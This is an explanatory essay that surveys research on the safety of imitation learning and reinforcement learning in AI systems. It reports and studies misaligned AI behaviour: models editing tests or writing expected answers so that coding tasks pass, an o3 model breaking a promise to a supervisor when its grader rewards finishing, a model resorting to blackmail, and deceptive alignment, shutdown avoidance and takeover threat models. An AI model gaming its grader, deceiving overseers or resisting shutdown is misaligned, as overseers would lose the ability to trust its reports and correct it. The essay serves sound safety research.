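*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) describes the danger that an approximate copy of a person could be more effective than the person. People make decisions partly by planning, so a good imitator should learn something close to their planning process, but it probably won't learn it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan the same way without that limit. Such a model might pursue intermediate goals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

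Krueger gives several reasons why this might not happen. Small mistakes in the copy could be harmless, and developers could choose models that can't plan. The person may also rely on information the model lacks, so the model might learn something quite different from the person's planning. He is very uncertain how much the problem matters.

### Could a good imitator cause human extinction?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator very probably would not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they had. An AI that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. The argument allows for approximate copying, as long as the errors aren't enormous. It doesn't cover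 lesser harms, since a perfect clone of a fraudster would commit fraud.

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, including Krueger's. As they restate it, his objection is that a model might learn "achieve this goal optimally" because it is a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would". They reply that a model capable of taking over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones. The demonstrations include many human actions that are plainly not optimal, and none that amount to taking over the world.

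This is a strong reply to the version they restate, but Krueger's own example is less extreme. His imitator differs from the person in how far ahead it plans, and demonstrations of short tasks may contain little evidence about that. Krueger has also suggested that a network could learn to plan before it learns the limits people place on their plans, which would make it dangerous for part of its training. Cohen and Hutter's reply is about what a model should learn eventually, so it doesn't rule this out.

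Another objection, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a model that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself be able to do such reasoning, which might lead to the conclusion that controlling humans is the best way to reach the goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. To predict what a businessperson will do, a model may work out which emails would get a computer factory built, but the factory won't be built unless someone sends them. The reply still holds if the model can send emails itself, as long as it sends only what the businessperson would have sent. It then depends on the copy being accurate, as the basic argument does.

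The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that takes its own recent text to be part of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter point out that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a model imitating one would write only a vague outline of how it happens. This argument applies to extinction but not to smaller crimes, which authors can describe in usable detail. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail because it had reverted to expectations about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. That model had also been trained with RL, but a pure imitator with an email account could plausibly do the same.

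The most widely discussed objection is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Part of the network might have its own goal and understand that it is in training. It would then imitate people well during training, so that training did not change its goal, and pursue the goal after release. Hubinger and colleagues drew their examples from RL, and Cohen and Hutter give two reasons why the argument fails for imitators.

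Their first reason is that this part of the network would have no cause to represent itself as existing in a lasting world. Training selects it only for helping to predict the next action, and nothing in its training shows its outputs affecting anything beyond that calculation. This argument is hard to rely on for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about how developers train and release language models. Cohen and Hutter would answer that a model can learn these facts without applying them to its own actions, and that a model that only predicts text may never need to.

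Their second reason seems stronger. During training, the scheming part would be useful only for approving the output of the part that imitates people. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually replace the scheming part or put it to better use. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't decisive, because the same weights might serve both parts.

The other two objections also involve hidden agents. In one, the part of the predictor that decides what to think about tries to take control of humanity so that it can predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that it would have no reason to think its choices affect anything outside the calculation. In the other, intelligent beings in a world that the predictor imagines feed it well-timed mistakes. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation of the training data leaves those beings out. Overall, they make a good case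 that extinction is an unlikely result of imitation alone. Their argument excludes long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible, which they want regulators to treat differently.

### Tying reinforcement learning to a clone

Developers often try to keep some of the safety of imitation during RL by penalising the model for behaving differently from the starting model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows why this penalty may fail when the starting model imitates people only approximately.

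Suppose a programmer would never delete a failing test, but a clone would delete it one time in a thousand. The clone is still an excellent copy, with a divergence from the programmer of only 0.001. Now suppose RL produces a model that always deletes the test. Its divergence from the programmer is infinite, because the programmer would never do this, but the penalty measures its divergence from the clone, which is log 1,000, or about 6.9. A developer might well allow that much over a long task, so the clone's rare error can become the RL model's usual behaviour.

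More demonstrations solve this only very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideally careful predictor must assign some probability to simple behaviours in new situations, including behaviours its demonstrators would never show, because it can't rule them out. An RL model can wait for a new situation and then switch to one of these behaviours with little penalty. New situations become rarer as the data grow, but they never stop occurring.

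In one experiment, the language model Mixtral played both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. The teacher was trained with RL to make the student's replies sound positive, with a strict limit on its total divergence from the original model, and it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the original model also assigned a high probability to further silence.

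With a limit of 10, the RL teacher could produce a pattern every time only if the pattern's original probability was at least about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a polite student with silence. GPT-3.5 preferred the original teacher's conversations about 85% of the time at this limit, and 89% of the time at a limit of 20. The experiment shows that a model can stay close to a clone while behaving very unlike a person, though the harm was minor and the theory concerns an idealised predictor.

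Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious clone that would consider every plausible account of the demonstrator and give each action the lowest probability that any account gives it. If three accounts give deleting a test a probability of 2%, 1% and zero, the clone would use zero. When the accounts differ, it would sometimes ask a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build this for a large language model.

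### Schulman's view of approval

Schulman was less worried about rewarding approval. In his 2024 interview with Patel, he said that RL from human feedback "does feel very safe", even with very smart models, because the model is trying to produce a message that a person will like and has no concern with anything else in the world.

He was less sure about long tasks with tools, where a model can take many actions before anyone judges the result and might have an incentive to do strange things along the way. He found it hard to see why a model would take over the world to write a well-specified app, but thought an instruction such as "make money" might lead to harmful behaviour. His confidence therefore depended on the model being rewarded for a message that a person could read and having little opportunity to affect anything else.

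### Testing whether a model serves its grader

Since 2024, developers have greatly expanded RL on tasks with tools, often using automatic graders in place of people. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how this training can affect a model. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 because stray text in the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even ones.

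Reward-seeking is usually invisible, because a model that serves its grader and one that serves its users act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents that gave them opposite beliefs. In one version, the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the alternative. In the other, the preferences were reversed. If R is the share of programs written in style f, the measure is

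R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Using only documents about the grader would not have been enough to show this, because a model might adopt the grader's style assuming that users wanted it too.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in an RL run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as RL continued. In similar contests between users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law, the gaps changed much less.

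The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and leaders who wanted honesty, and others described the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
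|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke fewer promises than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. More RL had made the model's honesty depend far more on what the grader rewarded, rather than making it dishonest in general. An honesty test could therefore give a very misleading result if the model recognised it as a test.

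Rewarding a model for cheating strengthens the same tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used RL to train two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average gap was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

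Cloning can also produce a model that tries to please its grader. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three models on demonstrations of pleasing the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, and the method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The o3 result is more worrying because the tendency grew without anyone setting out to demonstrate it. *Physics of RL* offers a possible reason, based on a mathematical toy model. More varied RL should favour working out what the grader wants, because that earns reward on every task, while a trick for one task earns reward only there.

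The evidence comes from a single RL run and mostly from short programming tasks, and it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. Fine-tuning on the documents might also have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders. But other recent evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI found that, by the end of such training, a model's reasoning about tests could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into their code, though not yet very coherently.

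These findings support Schulman's reservation more than they contradict his main claim, because the o3 run was not ordinary training on human approval of chat messages. Training on human approval can even repair damage from other rewards. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which models learned to cheat on real coding tasks and became broadly misaligned, and varied safety training with human feedback was one of three remedies that worked. OpenAI also reports that the benefits of rewarding good traits persisted under adversarial pressure.

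However, Schulman's reason for feeling safe looks weaker now. If a model's only goal is approval, it will be honest only when it predicts that honesty will earn approval. This matters little when a person can check every message, but much more when the model acts for hours and the person sees only the result.

### Systems that combine both

Current systems go through RL after imitation, so Cohen and Hutter's argument about pure imitators doesn't cover them. But imitation still determines where RL starts. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), the research group Geodesic shows how much the starting point could matter. In its simplest model, training pushes the score of each strategy i by an amount proportional to

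pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Here pᵢ is how often the model uses the strategy, rᵢ is the strategy's average reward and r̄ is the model's overall average reward. Suppose an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.8, because some tasks are too hard, while cheating always gets 1 and giving up always gets 0.

| How often the model is honest, cheats, gives up | Push on honest attempts | Push on cheating |
|---|---|---|
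| 19%, 1%, 80% | +0.121 | +0.008 |
| 98%, 2%, 0% | −0.004 | +0.004 |

At first, RL reinforces honest attempts about 14 times as strongly as cheating, because they are more common. Once the model has almost stopped giving up, honest attempts earn slightly less reward than average and cheating starts to replace them. Good demonstrations can therefore delay cheating, but in this setup enough RL always leads to it.

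The starting point has a more lasting effect when two strategies earn the same reward. A wish to help and a wish to score well might lead to the same actions on every training task, so the reward can't favour either. In Geodesic's model, whichever is more common at the start becomes steadily more common, and the difference shows only on new tasks. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned to answer as either Alice or Bob, about half the time each. RL then drove the probability of Alice towards 100%.

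It is not yet clear how well this describes large models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the effects of pre-training data on alignment weaken during later training but don't disappear, and Geodesic considers it an open question how well a good start holds up under heavy RL. If Geodesic's toy model is roughly right, demonstrations can help to settle a model's motives when different motives would earn the same reward. But if the grader gives cheating a higher reward, better demonstrations only give developers more time to fix the grader.
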